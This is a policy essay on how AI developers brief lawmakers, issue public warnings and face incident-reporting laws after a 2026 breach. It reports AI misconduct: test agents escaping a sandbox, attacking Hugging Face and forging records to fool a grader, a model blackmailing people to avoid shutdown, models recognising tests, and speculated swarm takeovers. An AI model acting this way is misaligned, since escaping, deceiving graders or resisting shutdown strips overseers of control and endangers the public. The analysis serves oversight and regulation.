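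The White House may also act before Congress does, so a company that briefed only Congress might be preparing the wrong people. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants to slow AI down, told a Washington meeting in September that Congress would take too long and that it would have to be "executive action". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the White House was recently weighing an executive order on frontier AI, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find security flaws. Only two months earlier, in early 2026, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk.

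### Whose drafts win

All four laws in the table drew on earlier work, which supports the second step. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because historians forget the drafts that never became law. Officials may also soon abandon a prepared plan. The Treasury asked for money to buy bad assets, but within weeks of getting it began putting capital directly into the banks.

If a disaster comes, the companies' ideas will compete with many others. The drafts in the table came from regulators, government departments and Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, whose article led to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Warren has been trying to do something similar with AI. In April 2026 she compared the debts behind the AI boom with those before 2008 and urged reforms before a crash (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event*, 2026). Josh Hawley,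 a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used September's alarm over AI to press Senate leaders for a vote on their existing bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

Lawmakers seem more likely to adopt industry drafts once the public has stopped paying attention. In 2013 the New York Times reported that suggestions from Citigroup appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen a Dodd–Frank rule on risky trading. Congress passed a version of it the following year. This case suggests that a company's lobbyists may have more influence five years after a catastrophe than in the first few weeks.

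### What developers know

Lawmakers do need help. Axios (2025) reported that at a hearing in December 2025, members of both parties could see that AI would make cyberattacks worse but didn't know what to do about it. According to an account posted by the Office of Rep. Min, questions at a House subcommittee's roundtable with AI executives and academics ranged from fake pornography to whether a model might refuse to support lethal military action.

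Developers know things that outsiders can't easily learn, such as how their models behave before release. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a House committee on models with advanced hacking abilities. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings help make sure Congress is "asking the right questions" (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026)).

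But knowledge inside a company doesn't always reach the people who need it. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues in writing that cutting back the water could be dangerous. The company did not pass the warning on to the plants. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open again, the operators made the same mistake, and the core partly melted.

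OpenAI had a similar weakness in 2026, when the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that on-call staff had found in June. A briefing those leaders wrote in early July would have been honest but wrong. Developers also know little about running a power station or closing a failing bank, and the law after a disaster would have to cover those too.

### Are the companies protecting themselves?

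Curi's account gives critics of the companies plenty of material. The executives in it are preparing for a catastrophe that many of them expect, and most of the preparation she describes concerns what Congress will do to them. AI companies had already built a large presence in Washington by mid-2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*). In June 2026, Axios (2026) called overriding state AI laws a top priority for the technology industry. A crisis would give companies a good opportunity to achieve this, because they could accept a federal kill switch in return for an end to state rules. Lieu says he would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further.

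The companies can reply that their leaders have publicly asked for more regulation. Cappelletti names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among those who disagree with Trump on this. If regulation really can't pass now, it is reasonable to prepare for a time when it can. A badly written shutdown order could cut off hospitals without stopping any downloaded models, so lawmakers should hear about such problems even from people who profit from raising them.

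A company's motives are hard to prove, but Congress can check what its briefings contain, and the kill-switch bill offers a fair test. The bill exempts structured tests from reporting, which makes some sense because developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose in these tests, and reporting all of it would overwhelm the department. But the exemption as written also covers a test that reaches another company's servers. Lawmakers could close this gap by ending the exemption as soon as a model reaches an outside system without permission. That would add to OpenAI's legal duties, and OpenAI is among the companies best placed to explain why the change is needed. A company that briefs Congress on the danger to hospitals but omits this change is protecting its own interests.

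Lawmakers can also get their information elsewhere. Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Sanders arranged a bipartisan briefing on AI's dangers for senators in September. A congressional committee could go further and run its own tabletop exercise, with developers, a hospital, a bank and an independent evaluator among the players. The developers would still explain how their models work, but they wouldn't choose the scenario or write the report.

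Self-protection can even improve safety when companies know they will share the blame. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations nine months after Three Mile Island because another accident at any plant could have shut down the whole industry. The institute sends experienced staff to inspect and grade members' plants. AI executives who expect one company's disaster to turn the public against all of them have the same reason to inspect one another, and they could start without new legislation.

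## What developers tell the public about danger

In October 2026, industry insiders anonymously told Axios that they expected a major event within a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a similar warning under his own name a month earlier.

Developers make at least four kinds of public statement about danger, and the consequences of being wrong differ for each. One kind is a warning, which is meant to make people act before harm happens. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. If the danger never appears, Amodei loses credibility, and people may ignore a later warning that is right. The loss of credibility may be small, though. Early in 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will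 test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this proved largely true inside Anthropic, but that the share at most other businesses was about 20% to 40%. Kahn still thinks Amodei is worth listening to.

In a technical disclosure, a company describes what its staff saw in a specific test. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude that they were about to shut it down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and other companies' models often did the same. Outside researchers can repeat such a test, so a company that misreports one has a fair chance of getting caught. Critics more often complain that the set-up pushed the model into misbehaving. Amodei replies that ordinary training may put models in similar situations, and that developers might notice only afterwards.

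Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus, a legal disclosure that lists what could make investors lose money. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. American law lets buyers sue over a false statement or a serious omission in a prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to include even remote dangers.

Amodei also offered reassurance in January, writing that the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act decisively and carefully. When a reassurance is wrong, much of the harm falls on people who relied on it, such as hospital managers who put off buying backups. The person who gave it may face no consequences until a disaster happens.

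### The call to slow down

Amodei published the September essay on the 12th, and one of the two reasons he gave for it was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thinks this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace developers' ability to understand and control their models.

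Amodei's other reason was the Hugging Face breach. He concedes that it hurt nobody and cost little, but argues that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm, a large group of agents working together, could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that such a swarm could exist within six to 12 months, which means by some point between March and September 2027, and be able to seize the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

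The slowdown he proposes would not halt training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three parts:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
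- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Amodei believes that even one or two extra years of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little use for a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to misbehave in ways researchers could learn from. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

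Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Supporting a joint slowdown commits a company to little until the others join, so their support alone isn't evidence that either would slow down. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Amodei has since outlined principles for legislation in a follow-up essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

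### What changed after January

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same technology nearly as fast, and if every democratic country held back, authoritarian ones would continue. He thought that at most a slight slowdown was possible, with democracies denying autocracies advanced chips and using some of the resulting lead to build more carefully. He supported laws that make companies disclose risks, but thought that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

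By September he believed he had such evidence. July's Hugging Face breach probably strengthened his view but can't fully explain the change, because Anthropic had already suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company did so days after filing confidentially to go public. Also in June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence of risk had been undeniable since Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of July he and more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

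His position on international competition changed less. In September he still wanted the United States to keep its lead, and he did not propose that Anthropic slow down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a pause by one developer would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

### Security experts on the botnet

Three days after the essay appeared, Sabin (2026) reported security specialists' reactions in the Axios article *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, a phone security company, thought it would be nearly impossible even for AI agents to take over the entire internet, because it consists of many separate networks and technologies. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

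Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the problem of computing power. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because it uses the devices it has hijacked, but every agent in a swarm needs a capable model and a computer that can run it. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the model's developer can monitor the swarm and cut it off. If it uses a downloaded model, somebody has to pay for the computing.

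This is a serious objection, but the July breach shows its limits. OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by shutting those computers down, yet staff took weeks to do so after the first signs of trouble. A swarm might also steal computing power from data centres it had broken into. Most devices in ordinary botnets, such as home routers and cameras, would provide little useful computing power.

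Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the present leads to them. Sabin adds that OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with their safety filters off, which isn't how customers use a model. But developers run tests like this on new models, so the conditions will recur with more capable agents.

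Other specialists took the danger more seriously. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. The NotPetya malware spread in this way in 2017, through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Amodei's figure is at least 20 times as large. Still, NotPetya controlled only a tiny part of the internet, so very large losses are more plausible than a complete takeover.

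People may still disagree in September 2027 about whether Amodei was right. He wrote that a swarm could be *capable* of a takeover, so a year without one would not refute him. He also gave no probability and did not define a takeover. A checkable forecast might give, for example, a 40% chance that by September 2027 a group of agents will be able to seize most of the machines in a sealed copy of a large network and hold half of them for a week against professional defenders.

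### The same dangers in the prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus has an unusually long section on risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 of 335 pages, or about 28% of the document. SpaceX's risk section took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%.

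The table sets Amodei's public statements beside prospectus passages reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Ortutay and Nolan, 2026).

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Agents out of control | A swarm could be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months | Autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention |
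| Speed | AI that builds AI could outrun human control, so the industry must slow down | Models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could hurt the business |
| Testing | Models can recognise tests, which makes the results much less certain | Models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, so Anthropic may become less able to measure their alignment |

The two columns describe the same dangers, but the right column's warnings about extinction and uncontrolled agents commit the speaker to less, because they include no odds or dates that could turn out to be wrong.

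Before the filing, The State of AI predicted that lawyers would describe catastrophic risks as ordinary business risks such as regulation, liability and damage to a company's reputation. The lawyers did so in the passage on speed, but elsewhere they named the threat to humanity explicitly. Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Victims might therefore go uncompensated even if a court found the company responsible.

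Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus is meant to help people decide whether to buy shares, so it has little about the risks to people who are not making that decision, such as a family living near a power station that an AI system might disable.

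The prospectus also does not independently confirm Amodei's warnings. Once a chief executive has publicly described a possible catastrophe, investors would have grounds to sue if the company left it out of the prospectus and it then happened.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Bloomberg reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products by making them sound dangerously good. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules of its industry to suit itself. The two suspicions combine into one argument:

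1. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful also advertises the AI, and makes the company that gives it look responsible.
2. This attracts customers and investors.
3. The rules the company asks for would burden its competitors more than itself.
4. The company therefore issues warnings for its own benefit.
5. The public should therefore discount them.

There is good evidence that concern about safety helps Anthropic commercially. Kahn reports that this concern has won the company business, because the work that makes models safer also makes them more reliable and easier to control. He calls Amodei's January essay as much a marketing message as a call to action, though he doesn't think Amodei is insincere. Amodei points out that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it publicly supported AI regulation and export controls. The company's models also improved that year,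 so speaking out may not have caused the rise, though it didn't prevent it.

However, some of the warnings could discourage customers. A bank choosing software, for example, would be concerned to read that the supplier may become less able to tell whether its product is aligned.

The evidence on regulation is mixed. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Amodei writes that it tried to spare smaller companies that are unlikely to build frontier models. A post archived by The Code, apparently also by Amodei, says that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and give small companies an advantage. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, expects regulation to do harm instead. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that any regulator would become "a DMV for AI", with long queues for testing and approval. Start-ups would find such delays harder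 to survive than rich companies would.

Exempting start-ups also doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic's main competitors are other frontier developers. A joint limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve their current ranking, and Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is convenient for the leading company. But Altman and Musk are unlikely to have endorsed a plan that they thought would help only Anthropic, although all three companies might like to spend less on competing with one another.

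People's sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their writing is. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. A delay would have been convincing because it would have been expensive. Letting evaluators work inside the company is also a sacrifice, but a much smaller one.

Anthropic has accepted larger losses in a different dispute. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic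 thinks the dispute might drive away customers however it ends. The refusal is hard to explain as marketing, although it was not a warning.

Some warnings come from people with no product to sell. Days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His accusation did not help either company.

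Anthropic clearly benefits from some of its warnings, but the evidence does not show that this is its only reason for issuing them. Even if it were, the public would be wrong to dismiss the warnings, because a company's motives don't determine whether a danger is real. The breach at Hugging Face was real, and METR investigated it independently. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a company's word, as they largely do with the botnet forecast.

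Karpf's main conclusion is that the industry should not police itself, because even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his moral concerns conflict with his financial interests.

### Secrecy

Details make a warning about an attack more convincing, but they could also help an attacker. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can break into software that many banks share. Criminals could copy the method if the developer published it, but if the developer announced only that its model threatens the banks, outsiders couldn't tell whether the claim was true.

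A partial solution comes from computer security, where the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. An AI developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of its full report on the first day. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered a word. When the report appears months later, readers can use the code to check that the company hasn't rewritten it to match events.

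Delaying disclosure works less well in biology. A company can fix a program and send the new version to every bank, but it can't update human bodies, so instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. Outside evaluators then have to review the evidence confidentially and publish only their conclusions.

Embedded evaluators could report on dangers at Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation can report a problem but can't make the company fix it.

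Companies withhold information to protect trade secrets and their reputations, as well as the public. A reader who finds a gap, like the redactions in Anthropic's August Risk Report, usually can't tell which reason explains it. A company can also choose which results to publish, such as frightening ones when it wants regulation or comforting ones when it wants customers.

Amodei could have published much of what critics found missing from the botnet forecast without helping any attacker, including a definition of a takeover, a probability and a test result that would change his mind. He could also have kept the technical reasoning private, published a cryptographic fingerprint of it and promised to release the full text in September 2027.

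### How the public responds

A poll of 2,140 American adults by The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Another 27% of adults thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

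The pollsters interviewed people between 24 and 28 September, about two weeks after Amodei's essay. Labow doesn't compare the results with opinion before the essay, so they don't show whether Amodei's warning changed people's views. Other events could also have affected the answers, such as OpenAI's announcement of its second pause on 25 September.

People may also want AI to slow down for reasons largely unrelated to runaway agents. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own.

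Neither party has gained an advantage from worry about AI. Only 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% thought neither could do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of the issue.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments on how warnings about AI affect people's concerns. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

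Those participants read news headlines, not appeals from someone who sells AI. Researchers could test whether the source matters by attributing the botnet forecast to Amodei for some readers, to a researcher who had resigned for others, and to a university scientist with no stake in any AI company for the rest.

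## What developers report and promise to governments

Amodei's warnings and Anthropic's prospectus are public. Governments can also obtain information that the public never sees, but companies must provide it only where a law requires it. Where no law does, much of this disclosure depends on promises that companies can break without penalty and on bills that Congress has not passed.

### What California requires

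SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026. It imposes some duties on every frontier developer and more on "large" ones, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| What the company produces | Which companies | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Large | Reviewed every year, with changes published within 30 days | The public |
| A transparency report, which for large companies includes their risk assessments | All | By the time a new model is released | The public |
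| A summary of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | Large | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| A report of any "critical safety incident" | All | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must report it within 24 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The report can be brief. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the required contents as the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model.

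The law sets no particular standard for the public documents, as the California State Assembly noted in its analysis. But it requires a large developer to follow whatever framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of at least three violations of California's AI safety law. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for its three major releases since May, the last of which was Astra. It had assessed those models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI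 says it is confident that it complies with the law.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but that would be a weak defence because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments their frameworks call for. Any fine would be small for OpenAI. If a court counted every missing tier separately, three models and four categories would make 12 violations, with a maximum fine of $12 million. That same month, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), so the fine would be at most 0.04% of that sum.

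A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. If OpenAI's framework had said only that staff would "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had much weaker grounds for its complaint.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

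- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is injured or dies.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

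Nobody is known to have been hurt in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception rule could have applied. The agents forged some of their records, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not cover the forgery. But the agents were trying mainly to fool the grader, not OpenAI's monitors. The emergency office's reading is therefore reasonable, but a court could disagree.

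Even if the law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have met the 15-day deadline. It found Hugging Face's credentials in its agents' files on 20 July and published its findings the next day. If the 15 days had instead run from the agents' first escape onto the internet, which staff noticed around 26 May, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in.

Other duties did apply to OpenAI in July, including following its framework and sending the state its summaries of internal risk. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

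State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Audits might have exposed OpenAI's leaky test environment, but only if the auditors had examined it before July. OpenAI opposed both bills, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

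### California goes to court

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the state Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over misleading statements and business practices that break other laws.

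Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while knowingly running dangerous ones in a flawed environment and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

The complaint also states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that SB 53's reporting system had not made public. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September, around the time reports emerged of a federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to describe all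 the incidents it knew about.

The 80 cases may differ widely in seriousness, because an agent that looks up the capital of France and one that takes over a server could both count as a loss of control. The state needs the details to tell how many of the cases resembled the July breach.

Bonta is asking for an injunction as well as money. An order requiring OpenAI to seal its test environments would probably affect the company more than a fine under SB 53 would, because the order would change how it trains every later model.

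### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks too, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office to oversee large developers within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so none of this applied in July. New York adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, so its rules might not cover a breach that injures nobody either.

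The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. A company that declines to sign the voluntary Code of Practice, as Meta did in 2025, still has to meet the act's requirements and may have to explain how it does so.

Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to reduce the risk. European officials can therefore see more than Californian officials do, while the European public may see less. The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

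- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

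The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but it happened three weeks before that power began. In addition, the act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to release this one. But the Code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development, so the Commission could argue that the duty to report begins before release.

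### Promises without penalties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

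1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as in use. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

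The first layer addresses what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than SB 53 does, because it covers models in training. A second team might also have questioned the decision to continue the hacking test in June. But the findings go to the company's own board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to tell a regulator or the public, or set any penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves.

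Basu reports that the accord mentions possible future laws, and that Amodei called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The same day, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, a board committee would need to hear directly from the staff who give such warnings, because executives could filter what reaches it.

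The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed. Google and Meta, which had accepted the White House accord, did not join.

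Companies also let government specialists test some models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The government has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has made similar voluntary arrangements. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary federal review of some frontier models before release.

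In 2025 the American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computers it was using, and OpenAI fixed them within a working day. But these arrangements focus on models that a company has released or is about to release, so they would probably have missed the model that attacked Hugging Face.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act had not become law when Amodei outlined his own proposals in November, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

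The bill would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents, whatever its revenue. Larger developers would also have to publish a framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The largest, roughly five companies, would have to keep a licensed outside organisation working permanently on their risks.

The bill would require developers to report theft of a model's weights, a model's deception of its developer outside a test for deception, and loss of control within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. It doesn't define loss of control precisely, but an agent that breaks out of its test environment seems to fit. On that reading, the bill would have required OpenAI to tell the government about its agents by about 29 May, six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

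| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Would an escape that hurt nobody count? | Time to report | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No, according to the emergency office | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | No | Unclear | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, but without fines until August | Doubtful for an unreleased model | 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
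| White House accord | No | It requires no reports to government | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | No, still a bill | Probably | 72 hours | $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

The bill would let the Department of Commerce suspend a model, including one that a company used only internally, if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and any renewal would require a new finding.

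A strict duty to report escapes could also give developers a bad incentive. A company can reduce the number of reports, and so appear to the department to be making progress, either by training models not to try to escape or by training them, perhaps unintentionally, to escape only when no monitor is likely to notice.

The most disputed clause would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If a court later struck down the federal reporting duties but left that clause standing, developers would have no reporting duties under either federal or state law. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that voids the clause if the federal duties are struck down.

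### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a federal law, published that November:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Someone tests the models and audits the company.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research completely.
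5. Government and industry control the pace at which the most capable models advance.

Anthropic had already worked out versions of the first two. Its June proposal called for a risk report at least every six months, incident reports within 15 days and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The proposal also included a power to block risky models. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested a system to rate and assign evaluators. This is a sensible precaution, because before the 2008 financial crisis banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds and could take their business elsewhere.

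The speed limit would be much harder to enforce. Anthropic relies partly on its staff's impressions to judge its threshold for automated research, and a regulator would need a measure that a company couldn't easily dispute. The regulator could, for example, cap the computing power that AI agents use for research, but the cap would gradually weaken as agents became more efficient.

Amodei has also changed his position on state laws. In June's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he accepted that a federal law could override state rules on the specific safety functions it covered. In November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This conflicts with the FRONTIER Act. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every regulation. Mowshowitz, who criticises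 much else in the essay, agrees with him on both points.

### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

By November, Anthropic had begun working with the embedded evaluators it had promised in September. Embedding evaluators goes further than the accord, under which an outside auditor needs only enough access to assess the company's controls.

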